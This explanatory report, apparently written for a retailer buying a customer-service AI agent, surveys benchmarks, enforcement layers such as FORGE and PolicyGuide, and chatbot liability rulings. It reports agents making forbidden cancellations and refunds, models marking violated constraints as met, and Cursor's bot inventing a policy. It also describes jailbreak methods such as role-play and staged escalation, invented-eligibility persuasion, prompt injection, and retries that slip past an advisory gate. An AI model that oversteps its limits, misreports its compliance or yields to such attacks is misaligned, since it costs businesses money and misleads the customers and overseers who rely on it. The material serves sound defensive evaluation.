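The manual in τ-bench fits into the agent's instructions, but many companies keep their rules in a large collection of articles. *τ-Knowledge* (Shi, Zytek and colleagues, 2026) tests that arrangement with an imaginary bank that has 698 documents. On average, each of its 97 tasks requires 9.5 tool calls and information from 18.6 documents. Some tools appear only in the documents, so an agent that doesn't find the right document can't take the right action.

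| Model and setting | pass^1 | pass^4 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, browsing the documents as files | 25.5% | 9.3% |
| GPT-5.2, searching by similarity of meaning | 24.7% | 13.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.5, given the right documents | 39.7% | 26.8% |
| GPT-5.5, choosing its own search method | 37.4% | 20.6% |

The first of these results was the best single-attempt score when Sierra released the test in March 2026. The GPT-5.5 result comes from a later update, Sierra's *𝜏-knowledge*. GPT-5.5's pass^4 is 55% of its pass^1, up from 36% for GPT-5.2 in March, so the newer model also repeats its successes more often. The comparison isn't exact, because GPT-5.5 had every search method available and ran at a higher reasoning setting, which lets a model produce more intermediate text before it answers. The newest models in the update are GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, so it has no scores for models released in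 September 2026, such as GPT-6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5.

Finding the right documents is only part of the difficulty. Even when Shi and colleagues gave models those documents, the best one failed six tasks in ten. They used language models to sort the failures, and attributed about 23% to inefficient searches and unwarranted assumptions. About 14.5% involved products whose terms affected one another, such as a savings account with a bonus rate that was still worse than another account's normal rate. Recommending the worse account would be bad advice, but it wouldn't break a rule.

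Two smaller groups of failures are closer to the retailer's problem. In about 5%, the agent carried out requests in an order that had bad consequences under the bank's policy. In about 4%, it trusted the customer over the records. In one task, the bank's system shows that a dispute is still under review, but the customer claims that all her disputes have been approved, and many agents pay the credit. A retailer's agent could make the same mistake if a customer claimed that someone had approved her £130.

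Sierra also says that weaker models search once, at the start, and work with whatever they found, while stronger models search again when the conversation changes, for instance when a customer mentions a medical emergency halfway through. This matters for Rule 3 if the retailer's injury procedure is in a help article, because an agent that looked up only the refund policy may never read it.

The bank's tasks are much harder than refunding a kettle, so the 25% and 37% figures don't predict how often the retailer's agent would succeed. Sierra sells customer service agents, so it benefits if buyers conclude that a model alone isn't enough. But it has published the tasks and code, so competitors can check the results.

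### What happens when customers push

τ-bench customers mostly want something reasonable. Varshney, Sreedhar and colleagues (2025), in *PLURALISTICBEHAVIORSUITE*, studied people who try to get a model to break a company's rules. They work at the chip company NVIDIA, and they used a model to write 300 company policies for 30 industries, such as a teaching assistant that must not edit students' essays. They put each policy in the system prompt and tested 1,100 of its rules in three ways.

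| Model | Forbidden request on its own | Forbidden request after a few harmless ones | Planned attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.2% | 0.1% | 25.1% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 1.8% | 1.7% | 38.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 3.9% | 7.9% | 76.8% |
| Qwen3 8B | 1.8% | 1.7% | 84.4% |

The instructions helped. GPT-4o gave a plainly forbidden answer to 0.2% of single requests with the policy in its prompt, compared with 9.6% without it. A longer conversation made little difference by itself, except for Llama 3.1 8B. The failures came when another model planned the conversation, adapted to each reply and moved gradually from innocent questions to forbidden ones. Role-play and requests for sample documents that looked like ordinary business both worked well at drawing out forbidden answers.

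The failure rates in the last column are higher than the risk in a single conversation, because the attacker could try up to five strategies against each rule, with up to seven turns each, and one success counted as breaking the rule. If the five attempts were independent, GPT-4o's 25.1% would mean a failure in about 6% of conversations. Agreement between the model that judged the replies and human reviewers was also only moderate, at 0.51 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

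The study tested older models without tools, so it is more relevant to what an agent says, as in Rule 2, than to refunds. Even GPT-4o's 0.2% failure rate would mean 20 failures in 10,000 plain requests for something forbidden.

A model can also break a rule that it can repeat word for word. In *Constraint Adherence Under Iterative Pressure in Multi-Turn LLM Ideation*, Kruthof (2026) asked seven models to write research proposals under fixed constraints, such as limits on resources. Over six turns, the user asked for changes such as making the proposal more novel or adding a component. After each of the first five turns, Kruthof made a separate copy of the conversation and asked the model there to restate the constraints. The models restated the constraints almost perfectly, but many of their proposals no longer met them.

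With Claude Opus 4.6 as the judge, the share of runs in which a model restated the constraints correctly but made a proposal that departed from them ranged from 7.9% for GPT-5.4 to 93.4% for Llama 3.3 70B. With GPT-5.4 as the judge, the range was 42.1% to 98.7%, so the rates depend heavily on the judge. Opus classed most departures as stretching a constraint, not breaking it outright. Human raters found outright violations in 36.6% of the proposals written under pressure and 7.7% of those written in one go.

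Kruthof's findings may not apply directly to refunds, because the study used research proposals and the user was asking for improvements, not trying to break a rule. But they suggest that asking an agent for its refund limit is a weak test of whether it will follow that limit. If it answers "£100", that shows only that the limit is in its instructions. The agent's statement that it has checked the policy is no better as evidence. In Kruthof's study, the models' own checklists covered 229 of the constraints they had departed from, and marked 223 of them as met. Reminding the models of the rules partway through cut Qwen3 235B's rate from 55.4% to 36.0% but barely changed Llama's.

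Newer models resist pressure better, according to the broadest of these studies. In *Conduct Under Pressure*, Parikh (2026) sent the same scripted messages to 60 models from 13 developers. In each of nine scenes, a user spends four turns pressing the model to accept a false claim, write something it shouldn't or endorse a bad plan. More capable models gave way less often, with correlations of −0.64 and −0.69 on the two sets of scenes. Capability and release date are so closely linked that Parikh could not tell which one mattered.

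The newest models held firm most reliably when someone asked for something improper. Seven of the nine OpenAI models released in 2026 held firm in scenes that included requests for fake customer reviews and a reference letter signed in someone else's name. All nine gave way in the one other scene of that set, where a nursing student wanted them to be happy that she was dropping out to run an online shop. They had usually warned her twice before apologising for the warnings, which many people would find reasonable.

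An unhappy customer who wants sympathy and £130 puts both kinds of pressure on an agent. Parikh's results don't show how an agent would respond to her, because the models had no company rules or tools, only a short instruction to answer in plain prose. Neither Varshney and colleagues nor Kruthof gave a current model both a company's refund rule and a tool for paying refunds.

### When the model underneath changes

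Replacing the model can change how the agent behaves even if its instructions stay the same. Updates usually improve behavior, but not in every respect. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o because it had made the model too agreeable, a fault that could be expensive in an agent that issues refunds. In OpenAI's tests of how well its models followed its own rulebook, GPT-4o scored 72%, GPT-5 Thinking scored 89%, and the later GPT-5.4 Thinking scored 87%. The two-point drop may mean little, but a buyer can't assume that each new version will follow instructions better than the last.

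Parikh's study offers a more specific case, because every model received the same instruction and messages. In the second set of scenes, Anthropic's models from the 4.5 generation onwards held their position every time until Claude Opus 5.5, which gave way in both runs of the nursing scene and once agreed to put a former manager's name on a reference letter that she hadn't written. Two runs per scene are thin evidence of how often Opus 5.5 gives way, but they show that a model may fail a test its predecessor passed.

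Changing the model can also affect how an agent works. On the bank's tasks, GPT-5.5 got better results than GPT-5.2 with fewer searches per task (9.1, down from 19.4). Sierra found that Claude Opus 4.6 was more inclined than Opus 4.7 to add helpful extras that nobody had requested. Among the models it tested, one of these extras was filing a fraud dispute when the customer had only asked for a new card. If the retailer had added an instruction to restrain the older model, the same instruction might make the newer one too cautious, so even an improved model should be tested again.

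The usual protection is *version pinning*, which means the vendor's software always requests one exact version of a model. Developers often put a date in the version's name, as in gpt-4.1-2025-04-14, which Varshney and colleagues used as their judge. A name without a date may refer to whatever version the developer currently offers.

A vendor can pin the model version and still change its settings. On the bank's tasks, GPT-5.2 passed 25.5% at its high reasoning setting and 11.6% with reasoning switched off. A vendor that lowers the setting to save money or speed up replies can truthfully tell the retailer that the model hasn't changed. The retailer therefore needs the vendor to pin both the version and the settings, and to report a change in either.

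Pinning is also temporary, because developers retire old versions. Parikh began running models in June 2026, and by 22 September Parikh could no longer run six of the original 60. For one of them, Llama 3 70B, Parikh substituted Llama 3.1 70B. A vendor whose pinned model is retired has to make the same kind of substitution while customers are using the agent.

The retailer's test results apply to its agent only until the developer retires the underlying model, and the notice period determines how long the retailer has to test the replacement. The developer notifies its own customer, the vendor. If the developer gives three months' notice and the vendor passes it on in the final week, the retailer has a week to find out whether the new model still follows the £100 limit.

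## How well do scripted steps and outside checks work?

Salesforce describes control over Agentforce as a series of levels. At the loosest level, the model decides what to do based on short descriptions of its jobs and tools. Builders can add written instructions, documents to consult, variables that store facts such as an order number, and actions that run as ordinary code. The tightest control comes from Agent Script, a language that lets builders mix fixed logic with text for the model.

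In one of Salesforce's examples, an agent shouldn't discuss orders until a customer has proved who she is. The builder creates a variable that records whether she has, and makes the order tools available only when it is true. Until then, the software withholds those tools from the model and sends the conversation to the verification steps.

The model still has to recognise that "where's my kettle?" is a question about an order, pick the email address out of the customer's message and word the replies. Picking out values is the riskiest of these jobs. A builder can set a variable from the result of an action, such as comparing the code the customer typed with the one the company emailed her, or let the model set it from the conversation. If the model sets it, the gate is still ordinary code, but the value that opens it depends on a trained tendency. The two versions look identical in a demonstration,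 so the retailer should ask what sets each variable that opens a gate.

Salesforce's performance figures, such as agents following instructions 95% of the time, are the vendor's own claims. A buyer would need to know which conversations Salesforce counted and what it counted as an instruction. Even if the figure is right, an agent given six instructions would follow all six only 74% of the time (0.95⁶), assuming the failures are independent.

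Intercom's procedures for Fin are similar in that staff describe most of each procedure in plain English and add fixed conditions where they want certainty.

JourneyBench, a set of simulated support conversations that Balaji, Mishra and colleagues published in 2026, provides some evidence that this kind of structure helps. They compared an agent that had the whole procedure in its prompt with one whose software tracked the current step and gave the model only that step's instructions. Over 703 conversations in three industries, the structured agent followed the procedure more often. GPT-4o-mini with the structure did better than the larger GPT-4o without it. Both models are old now, and a current model may gain less.

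### Taking a tool away

Skilder, a company that sells software for managing agents' tools, tested what happens when an agent has no access to a dangerous tool. The agent starts with a short list of roles, such as first-line support, and must load a role to get its instructions and tools. The software then refuses any call to a tool outside the loaded roles and any refund above $500. Giving the model a policy and enforcing that policy are therefore separate steps, and either can fail on its own.

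Stettler, Girardet and colleagues (2026), in *Progressive Skill Discovery as Access Control for Tool-Using LLM Agents*, ran six models ten times each through a conversation that turns adversarial. The user first gets ordinary help, then claims that a manager has verbally approved deleting some user accounts and that the deletion is urgent.

| Set-up | Agent behaved safely | Deletion tool out of reach |
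|---|---|---|
| One agent with every tool | 58.3% | 0% |
| Specialist agents, all available | 95.0% | 0% |
| Specialist agents, with the administrator excluded | 100% | 100% |
| Skilder | 100% | 100% |

A vendor with the specialist agents in the second row could advertise 95% safe behaviour, even though nothing would have stopped the unsafe 5%. The third row weakens the case for Skilder's product, because excluding the administrator worked just as well. The protection came from removing the tool, which the retailer can often do without buying anything.

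The experiment is limited because Skilder's staff tested their own design, using a simulated access layer and invented data. They report that no forbidden call got through, but this is roughly what one would expect from code written to block such calls.

Delivery was less reliable. Two of the models, Qwen 3.5 and Ministral 3, often failed to complete the loading steps in several scenarios, which left the agent without the role's instructions or tools. Stettler and colleagues reasonably count these runs separately from enforcement failures, but a buyer should ask for both numbers, since an agent that never reaches the refund tool will appear to obey the refund limit.

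### A second model that checks each action

Many rules depend on what the customer has agreed to, so software that has access only to the tool call can't check them. *POLICYGUARD* (Kang, Yu and Hwang, 2026) used a second model for this. Whenever the agent tries to change an account, the second model reviews the whole conversation, the company's policy and a checklist for the tool being called. It either allows the call or blocks it and sends the agent a message explaining what is missing. For instance, an agent that tries to book a flight without having offered insurance has to go back and offer it.

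PolicyGuard was tested on τ²-bench, a successor to τ-bench with customer service tasks for an airline, a shop and a phone company. The table gives pass^4, the share of the 50 airline tasks completed successfully in all four attempts. ToolGuard, the comparison system, uses ordinary code to check the details of a tool call and has no access to the conversation.

| Agent's model | No check | ToolGuard | PolicyGuard |
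|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 46% | 52% | 58% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 72% | 58% | 78% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 48% | 44% | 60% |

ToolGuard made two of the three agents worse because it blocked too many legitimate changes. To test how much the conversation mattered, Kang and colleagues hid it from a version of their own checker. The agent then failed all 104 runs where the right outcome was a change to a booking, because the checker couldn't check whether the customer had agreed.

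PolicyGuard's gains came almost entirely from better refusals. With it, every agent refused in all four attempts at each of the 24 tasks that called for refusal. On the 26 tasks that called for a change, GPT-5.4 and Gemini were no more reliable than before, and Claude improved from 13 tasks to 15. The overall gain for some models could be due to chance, though the combined results for all three are stronger evidence of an improvement.

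### A second model that follows the whole procedure

A check on actions runs only when the agent tries to act. In much of a phone company's support, the agent takes no action on the account. It asks the customer to test her connection, change a setting and test again. If the agent skips the first test, a check on account changes won't detect the omission.

The same researchers built PolicyGuide for such cases (Kang, Yu and Hwang, 2026). A model first turns the written policy into a flowchart. During the conversation, a second model identifies where each of the customer's requests is on the flowchart and gives the agent its next step. Ordinary code stores these positions between turns, so the model doesn't have to keep track of them.

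| GPT-5.4, pass^4 | Alone | With PolicyGuard | With PolicyGuide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | 46.0% | 58.0% | 62.0% |
| Shop | 59.6% | 60.5% | 61.4% |
| Phone company | 19.3% | 20.2% | 61.4% |

The average rose from 42% to 62%, mostly because of the improvement at the phone company. This is consistent with the policies, since by the researchers' count, 27 of the phone company's 50 requirements prescribe an order of steps, compared with two of the airline's 43 and one of the shop's 28. The improvement at the shop, which most resembles the retailer, is too small to distinguish from chance.

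Putting the flowchart in the agent's own instructions, with no second model to track progress, worked far less well. On a set of 40 shop tasks, it cut pass^4 from 57.5% to 35.0%. A vendor's diagram of a refund procedure is just more text for the model to read unless software tracks the agent's position in it.

PolicyGuide also has a gate, which Kang and colleagues call advisory. It blocks the agent's first unauthorised account change after each customer message, then lets further attempts through until the next message. This avoids an endless loop of attempts and blocks, but it also lets the agent make the change by trying again. When Kang and colleagues forced ten immediate retries in each of 13 test conversations, all 130 went through. Retries also went through after the second model had crashed. A buyer should ask any vendor what its product does when an agent retries a blocked action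 and when the checker is down.

Persuasive customers could still get past both systems. On 20 airline tasks in which a simulated customer invents reasons she qualifies for something, the attack succeeded in 20.0% of runs against the agent alone, 12.5% with PolicyGuard and 8.7% with PolicyGuide. PolicyGuide probably does better because its second model accepts facts about eligibility only when a tool has confirmed them. The remaining 8.7% isn't surprising, because this check still relies on a model.

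An agent can also reach the right result without following the required procedure. With PolicyGuide, 142 of 160 phone-company runs ended correctly, but only 90 of those included every required step in the right order. Without it, 79 runs ended correctly, and 28 of those included every step in order. The retailer would therefore learn little from a pass rate about whether its agent had, say, checked a customer's identity before discussing her order.

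### Rules in code that can use the conversation

In *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues (2026) again use ordinary code to decide whether a tool call is allowed, but give that code far more information. Their system, FORGE, records every message, tool call and tool result, along with which earlier events could have influenced each one. When the agent attempts a tool call, FORGE turns this record into simple facts, such as "the agent has looked up this reservation", and compares them with rules written in Datalog, a language for logical rules. If any rule forbids the call, FORGE blocks it and gives the agent the reason. The agent can then try something else, but each new attempt goes through the same check.

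One airline rule concerns cancellations. Once the agent has looked up a reservation, FORGE blocks the cancellation unless at least one of these conditions holds:

- The ticket is in business class.
- The airline cancelled the flight.
- The customer booked within the last 24 hours.
- The customer has travel insurance and is cancelling because of health or weather.

Suppose a customer booked an economy ticket by mistake three days ago and has no insurance. She may say the booking was an accident, then say her plans changed, and then plead for an exception. The agent may give in and request the cancellation, but it doesn't go through because the reservation meets none of the conditions.

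The shop's rules show how code can take earlier events into account, which the retailer's running total also requires. After a return, an exchange or a cancellation, FORGE locks the order against further changes. It also allows refunds only to the original payment method or a gift card already on the customer's profile. In the tests, it blocked 24 calls because of the refund's destination.

The researchers ran three models through the airline's 50 tasks and the shop's 114, four times each, with and without FORGE. The agents' instructions included the written policy in both cases, so the comparison shows what enforcement adds.

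| Agent's model, pass^4 | Airline, instructions only | Airline, with FORGE | Shop, instructions only | Shop, with FORGE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 64.0% | 72.0% | 77.2% | 78.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | 34.0% | 62.0% | 64.0% | 67.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76.0% | 68.0% | 74.6% | 77.2% |
| Average | 58.0% | 67.3% | 71.9% | 74.6% |

Gemini's count of fully reliable airline tasks fell from 38 to 34 with FORGE, but the checks do not appear to have caused the drop. FORGE blocked nothing in any of the tasks that account for it. An agent that FORGE never blocks gets no feedback from it, so Palumbo and colleagues attribute such differences to chance.

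The same reasoning makes GPT-5.2's result somewhat less impressive. Its number of fully reliable tasks rose by 14, from 17 to 31. Ten of those came from the 19 tasks in which FORGE blocked something, where the number rose from one to 11. The other four came from tasks in which FORGE blocked nothing, so they were probably luck.

The clearest evidence comes from tasks in which an action was blocked. Across all three models, pass^4 rose from 6.1% to 51.5% on the 33 such combinations of task and model at the airline, and from 48.6% to 66.7% on the 72 at the shop. After a block, the agent usually went on to complete the task correctly, succeeding in 52 of the 68 airline runs with a block and 108 of the 131 at the shop.

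In those 199 runs, about 10% of the total, capable models attempted something the rules forbade even though they had been given the policy. Some attempts were trivial, such as listing an unchanged item in an exchange. But agents also tried to cancel bookings that didn't qualify and to add bags that nobody had requested.

### What FORGE's rules miss

Some of the airline's rules depend on what customers say. For example, whether an insured customer can cancel depends on her reason, which software has to find in her messages. Kang and colleagues object that the airline rules published with an earlier version of the system looked for the reason by searching for words from hand-picked lists, which fails when a customer phrases things differently.

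They seem to be right about the weakness. In one of FORGE's own test cases, the software didn't recognise the customer's wording of her reason. The handwritten rules still gave the right result because they offered other routes to a cancellation.

The airline rules are also weak on consent. They require the customer to confirm a change, but any earlier confirmation in the conversation counts, even one about a different reservation. A customer's yes to a seat change could therefore satisfy the rule for a cancellation. The shop's rules are stricter, since an earlier confirmation counts only if it matches the order and the details of the action.

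Companies may want to have a model write the Datalog from their existing policy. Palumbo and colleagues tried this five times for the airline and tested each translation on three tasks, with five runs of each task. Two of the five translations did as well as the handwritten rules, and on average 89% of runs were correct. The worst translation failed all five runs of one task because it required a covered reason for every cancellation, and so blocked one that it should have allowed. The policy requires a covered reason only if the customer is relying on insurance.

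The mistake slipped through because the researchers had checked each translation against recorded conversations, and all three attempted cancellations in the relevant recording should have been blocked. A rule that blocked every cancellation would therefore have passed. Likewise, if the retailer tests its £100 limit only with refunds that should be blocked, it won't notice a limit that also blocks £80 refunds.

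The written policy also told agents to make one tool call at a time, but nobody turned that instruction into a Datalog rule. With FORGE running, agents still made several calls at once in about a third of the airline turns that involved tools. τ²-bench doesn't score compliance with that instruction, so the breaches didn't affect the results. A vendor that claims to enforce "your policy" should be able to list which sentences of the policy have been turned into rules and which haven't.

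### Why two studies disagree about the phone company

Palumbo and colleagues left out the phone-company tasks because they considered them nearly solved, since the best system on the public leaderboard passes more than 98%. But in the PolicyGuide study, GPT-5.4 on its own scored 19%.

Counting only tasks that succeed in all four attempts explains some of the gap. But even on a single attempt, GPT-5.4 passed 38%, still 60 points below the leaderboard figure. The rest must come from differences in the systems or in how people ran them. The leaderboard figure is the best entry's score, while the 38% comes from one model in one set-up. Kang and colleagues also don't state how much reasoning they allowed GPT-5.4, a setting that more than doubled GPT-5.2's score on Sierra's bank tasks. A low setting may be the main cause here, but neither paper includes the comparison needed to test this.

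This affects what buyers can conclude from PolicyGuide's biggest gain. The gain shows that step-by-step guidance can greatly improve an agent that fails most of its tasks, but a system that already passes 98% has almost no room to improve. When a vendor quotes an improvement, the buyer should ask for the starting score and the settings behind it.

### What the checks cost

Checks in code take almost no time. With 32 agents running at once, FORGE typically returned a decision in 0.72 milliseconds, measured from the agent's side. The average airline conversation grew from 67.1 to 70.7 seconds, and the average shop conversation didn't get longer. In another FORGE test, where agents had to get approval before using a medical database, conversations took 13% longer, mainly because agents had to go back for approval and try again.

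Adding a second model makes conversations much slower. PolicyGuide lengthened shop conversations from 34.6 to 193.6 seconds. It ran about seven times per conversation, so each check added roughly 20 seconds. It also cost about $0.34 per conversation for the shop and $0.56 for the phone company. The retailer could limit the delay by using a second model only for refunds and complaints, or by choosing a smaller, faster one.

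Checks can also make an agent less helpful. AgentDojo is a benchmark for prompt injection through material such as emails and web pages. Palumbo and colleagues used it to test GPT-4o, now an old model, with rules that trace where each detail of an action came from. For example, an agent that has read untrusted material is allowed to send something only to a destination that comes from the user's request or another trusted source.

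| Protection | Attacks that succeeded | Ordinary tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| Repeating the user's request to the model | 14.1% | 83.7% |
| The same, plus FORGE's rules | 0.9% | 62.5% |
| The same, plus a stricter set of rules | 0.6% | 33.2% |

FORGE's rules stopped nearly all the attacks, but the agent completed a quarter fewer ordinary tasks. The stricter set of rules, which blocks any consequential action once the agent has read something untrusted, cut the number of ordinary tasks completed by more than half and was hardly any safer.

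At the airline and the shop, by contrast, checks raised the average success rate, probably because of the kind of rules they enforced. "Refund only to the original card" forbids things that an agent should never do, so enforcing it doesn't block legitimate requests. A rule about untrusted material is a precaution, and it will sometimes stop an agent that was doing what the user wanted. If a vendor's agent reads customers' attachments or emails, the retailer should ask how many legitimate requests the agent's protections block.

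Some attacks needed no tool call. In one, the attacker wanted the agent to recommend a particular hotel. FORGE checked the agent's actions but not its final replies, so the recommendation reached the user unchecked. In the table, ten of 4,745 attempted attacks actually took effect against FORGE's rules, and all ten were of this kind. The retailer's ban on unlisted discounts would have the same gap, since the agent could offer a discount in a reply without calling a tool.

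### What a scripted step leaves to the model

In a scripted refund procedure, code can guarantee the sequence of steps, so the agent looks up the order before paying anything and waits for approval before refunding more than £100. The model still determines whether the script starts, which order and reason go into it, and what the customer reads afterwards.

How much else the retailer can hand to code depends on its policy. Kang and colleagues sorted the 28 requirements of τ²-bench's shop by the information needed to check them. Fourteen need only the company's records, which show, for example, whether an order has arrived or a gift card has enough money on it. Thirteen need the conversation, and one needs both. Before signing, the retailer could ask a vendor to sort the retailer's rules in the same way, because those that need only records shouldn't depend on a model.

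The retailer can also make some rules checkable from records instead of the conversation. If the customer presses a button marked "Refund £80 to my original card", code can check that she agreed to that amount, and no model has to interpret a reply like "yeah go on then". A menu of reasons would also record why she says she wants the refund, though she can still choose "arrived damaged" if she broke the item herself.

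## Can a vendor enforce rules about what the agent says?

Software can compare a refund with the £100 limit, but Rule 2, the ban on promising discounts that aren't on the price list, gives it much less to work with. Suppose the price list has no discount on kettles, and an engineer writes a check that holds any draft reply containing a percentage that isn't on the list. It would treat these five replies as follows:

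| Draft reply | Breaks Rule 2? | What the check does |
|---|---|---|
| "You'll get 20% off your next kettle." | Yes | Holds it |
| "I'll knock a fifth off next time." | Yes | Sends it |
| "The next one's on us." | Yes | Sends it |
| "Yes, that's right," when the customer has asked whether she gets 20% off | Yes | Sends it |
| "I'm afraid I can't offer 20% off." | No | Holds it |

The engineer could add "a fifth" and "on us" to the search, but there would always be more phrases to add. No list would catch the reply "Yes, that's right", because the promise is in the customer's question. A model that checks replies therefore has to read the customer's messages too, so the vendor can't keep the customer's story from it, as it can with a model that judges refunds.

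The check also has to finish before the customer sees any of the reply. Some chat products display a reply word by word as the model produces it, so a check on the complete reply comes too late. FORGE, the rule-checking system in the previous section, didn't check final replies.

Restricting what an agent can do doesn't restrict what it can tell a customer. *The Bot Gave Away the Store* describes a case in which a customer got a support bot to produce a code for 80% off, though the bot had no authority to offer discounts. The order system rejected the code, but the customer typed it into the comments on a large order and paid a deposit. The owner had to refund the deposit, cancel the order and explain that the code was worthless.

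### Moffatt v. Air Canada

The best-known ruling on a chatbot's statements is *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), decided by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal. Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares on 11 November 2022, the day Moffatt's grandmother died. The chatbot replied that customers who had already travelled could apply for the reduced fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue. The reply linked to a page on the airline's website that said the policy didn't cover requests made after travel.

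Moffatt bought full-price flights from Vancouver to Toronto and back, then applied for the reduction. Air Canada refused. One of its representatives later admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words" and said the airline had noted the problem so it could update the chatbot.

Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. Christopher Rivers, who decided the case, said that this in effect treated the chatbot as a separate legal entity, and called it "a remarkable submission". Air Canada also pointed out that the correct policy was on its website, but Rivers considered the chatbot part of the website and saw no reason why a customer should trust one part of the site more than another. The airline also relied on terms in its tariff, the contract that governs its flights, but Rivers rejected this argument because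 it hadn't supplied the relevant terms.

Rivers found the airline liable for negligent misrepresentation, meaning that it made a statement without taking reasonable care and a customer lost money by reasonably relying on that statement. He awarded C$650.88 in damages, C$36.14 in interest and C$125 in fees, a total of C$812.02.

The ruling has little formal authority. The tribunal handles claims of up to C$5,000, according to AHBL's *Recent Aviation Decisions from the British Columbia Civil Resolution Tribunal*. Moffatt had no lawyer, an employee represented the airline, and Rivers decided the case on written evidence. A lawyer quoted by Pinsent Masons said the ruling's effect was limited to that case. The ruling doesn't bind courts in England and Wales, but an English court would probably reason in much the same way, according to Legal 500's *Deploying Chatbots, Don't Overlook The Legal Risks*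 (2026).

The decision also contains almost nothing about the technology, because Air Canada gave the tribunal no information about the nature of its chatbot. PYMNTS's *Courts to Companies* (2026) treats the case as an example of hallucination, in which a model invents something and states it as fact. That may be wrong, because the conversation took place before ChatGPT was released, and an employee could have written the faulty answer for the chatbot to repeat. If so, the case shows a risk of fixed text, since a stored mistake goes to every customer who asks the question.

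### Cursor's invented policy

There is no such doubt about Cursor, which sells an AI coding assistant. In April 2025, some of its users were logged out whenever they switched devices. One asked customer support about it and received an email from "Sam" that, according to eWeek, called one device per subscription "a core security feature". Sam was an AI support bot, and the policy didn't exist. The story spread on Reddit and Hacker News, and Fortune reported a wave of cancellations. Michael Truell, one of Cursor's founders, wrote on Reddit that there was no such policy and that users could work on several machines.

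Rule 2 would not have covered Sam's email. The retailer worries about an agent that promises too much, but Sam told customers they were entitled to less than they had paid for. A filter for unauthorised discounts would also pass a reply wrongly telling a customer that she can't return a faulty kettle.

### Later rulings in Germany and China

In May 2026, the Higher Regional Court of Hamm in Germany ordered Aesthetify, a company that sells beauty treatments, to stop claiming that its two managing directors were specialists in plastic and aesthetic surgery. The company's chatbot had made the claim to website visitors. The directors are doctors but hold no specialist qualification, and a consumer association sued. The court threatened a fine of up to €250,000 for each culpable repetition.

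Aesthetify argued that the chatbot worked autonomously. But after a warning letter from the association, the company had added an instruction to answer such questions neutrally and a filter that suppressed the German word for a medical specialist. According to the German law firm Härting, the court took these changes as evidence that the company could direct what the chatbot said. The court also held Aesthetify responsible for the outside firm that had set up the chatbot, and rejected the argument that customers know AI makes mistakes.

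The court left open whether a company is responsible for false answers that a customer draws out with leading questions. This matters for Rule 2, because customers will ask the agent for discounts. The ruling may also change. In June 2026 it was not yet final, according to CMS's *Verbraucherzentrale Nordrhein-Westfalen e.V.v. Aesthetify GmbH* (2026), and the court had allowed an appeal to Germany's Federal Court of Justice.

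DLA Piper's *The emerging common law of chatbots* (2026) suggests that the Canadian and German decisions may in effect impose strict liability, under which a company is liable however careful it was. That fits the German ruling better than the Canadian one. Rivers asked whether Air Canada had taken reasonable care, so a company that could show how it tested and checked its chatbot would have had a better defence than the airline offered. DLA Piper found no similar American decision as of June 2026.

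In January 2026, China's Hangzhou Internet Court rejected a compensation claim from a user surnamed Liang. An AI system had invented a campus for a university he asked about and, when he challenged it, promised to compensate him if it was wrong. Sixth Tone reports that the court rejected the claim because an AI system can't make a binding promise by itself and the developer hadn't authorised it to make one on the company's behalf. Neither side appealed, according to Gowling WLG.

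This offers the retailer little reassurance, because Liang was asking a general-purpose system about a university its provider didn't run, whereas the retailer's agent would be quoting the retailer's own prices on its own website. Another legal briefing on Mondaq explains that if a chatbot lacks authority, its promise may not change the contract but can still mislead the customer. The briefing adds that a general warning about errors may count for less when the company has put the chatbot inside its official app and lets it answer without qualification.

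### What each control guarantees

Vendors have five main ways to control replies.

| Control | What it guarantees | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed text | The exact wording | The text is wrong, or it answers a different question |
| Answers limited to retrieved passages | Nothing, unless the reply consists of exact quotations | The model adds to the passages or misapplies them |
| Check of the reply against its source | Nothing; it catches some unsupported claims | The source is wrong, or the checker errs |
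| Classifier | Error rates that someone can measure | Misses and false alarms |
| Refusal of a whole topic | That certain words never appear, if code removes them | Other words carry the same meaning, and true answers disappear too |

With fixed text, the model picks an answer from an approved list and the vendor's software sends the stored words. A template can take the price from a database so that the price stays current. This guarantees only the stored words. If the software also lets the model add a friendly sentence, that sentence can contain an unapproved 20% discount.

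A vendor may promise that its agent answers "only from your approved content". Often the software pastes in retrieved passages with an instruction to use nothing else, which the model tends to follow because of its training. Aesthetify told the court that its chatbot used only material such as the company's web pages and FAQs. Nobody disputed that this material contained no false claim about the two directors. But the website had advertised other doctors as specialists, and the model may have applied that title to the directors.

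Software can enforce a stricter version of this control, in which the agent replies only with quotations and code checks that each one appears word for word in an approved document. The customer then reads only what the company wrote, but the quotation may come from the warranty for a different appliance. According to Mondaq's briefing, a chatbot can also describe a policy correctly and still apply it wrongly to a particular customer.

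A check against the source usually uses a second model to compare the draft reply with the retrieved documents and look for claims they don't support. It would have had a good chance of catching Sam's policy, which no document supported. It would have been less reliable for Air Canada, whose chatbot contradicted its web page, because the result would have depended on which of the two the checker treated as the source.

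The retailer should ask whether the customer's own messages count as a source. If they do, her claim that a colleague offered 20% off would count as support for a reply confirming the discount. A checker designed to find factual errors may also let promises through, because a promise such as "I'll take 20% off next time" describes something that hasn't happened yet.

To refuse a whole topic, the software first has to recognise it. If a model does that, the control is still a classifier. Aesthetify's word filter was ordinary code, so it could guarantee that a particular word never reached a customer. A simple search for *Facharzt*, the singular, doesn't find *Fachärzte*, the plural that the chatbot had used, so the filter presumably covers both. The filter would not stop the chatbot from calling the directors "leading surgeons". A filter that removes the word everywhere also blocks true statements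 about any doctor at the practice who does hold the qualification.

### What a classifier's error rates mean in practice

Suppose the retailer's agent drafts 100,000 replies and 500 of them contain an unauthorised promise. A classifier detects 95% of those and wrongly flags 2% of the rest. These rates are invented, but a vendor could present them as good results.

| | Blocked | Sent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
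| Replies with an unauthorised promise | 475 | 25 | 500 |
| Sound replies | 1,990 | 97,510 | 99,500 |
| All replies | 2,465 | 97,535 | 100,000 |

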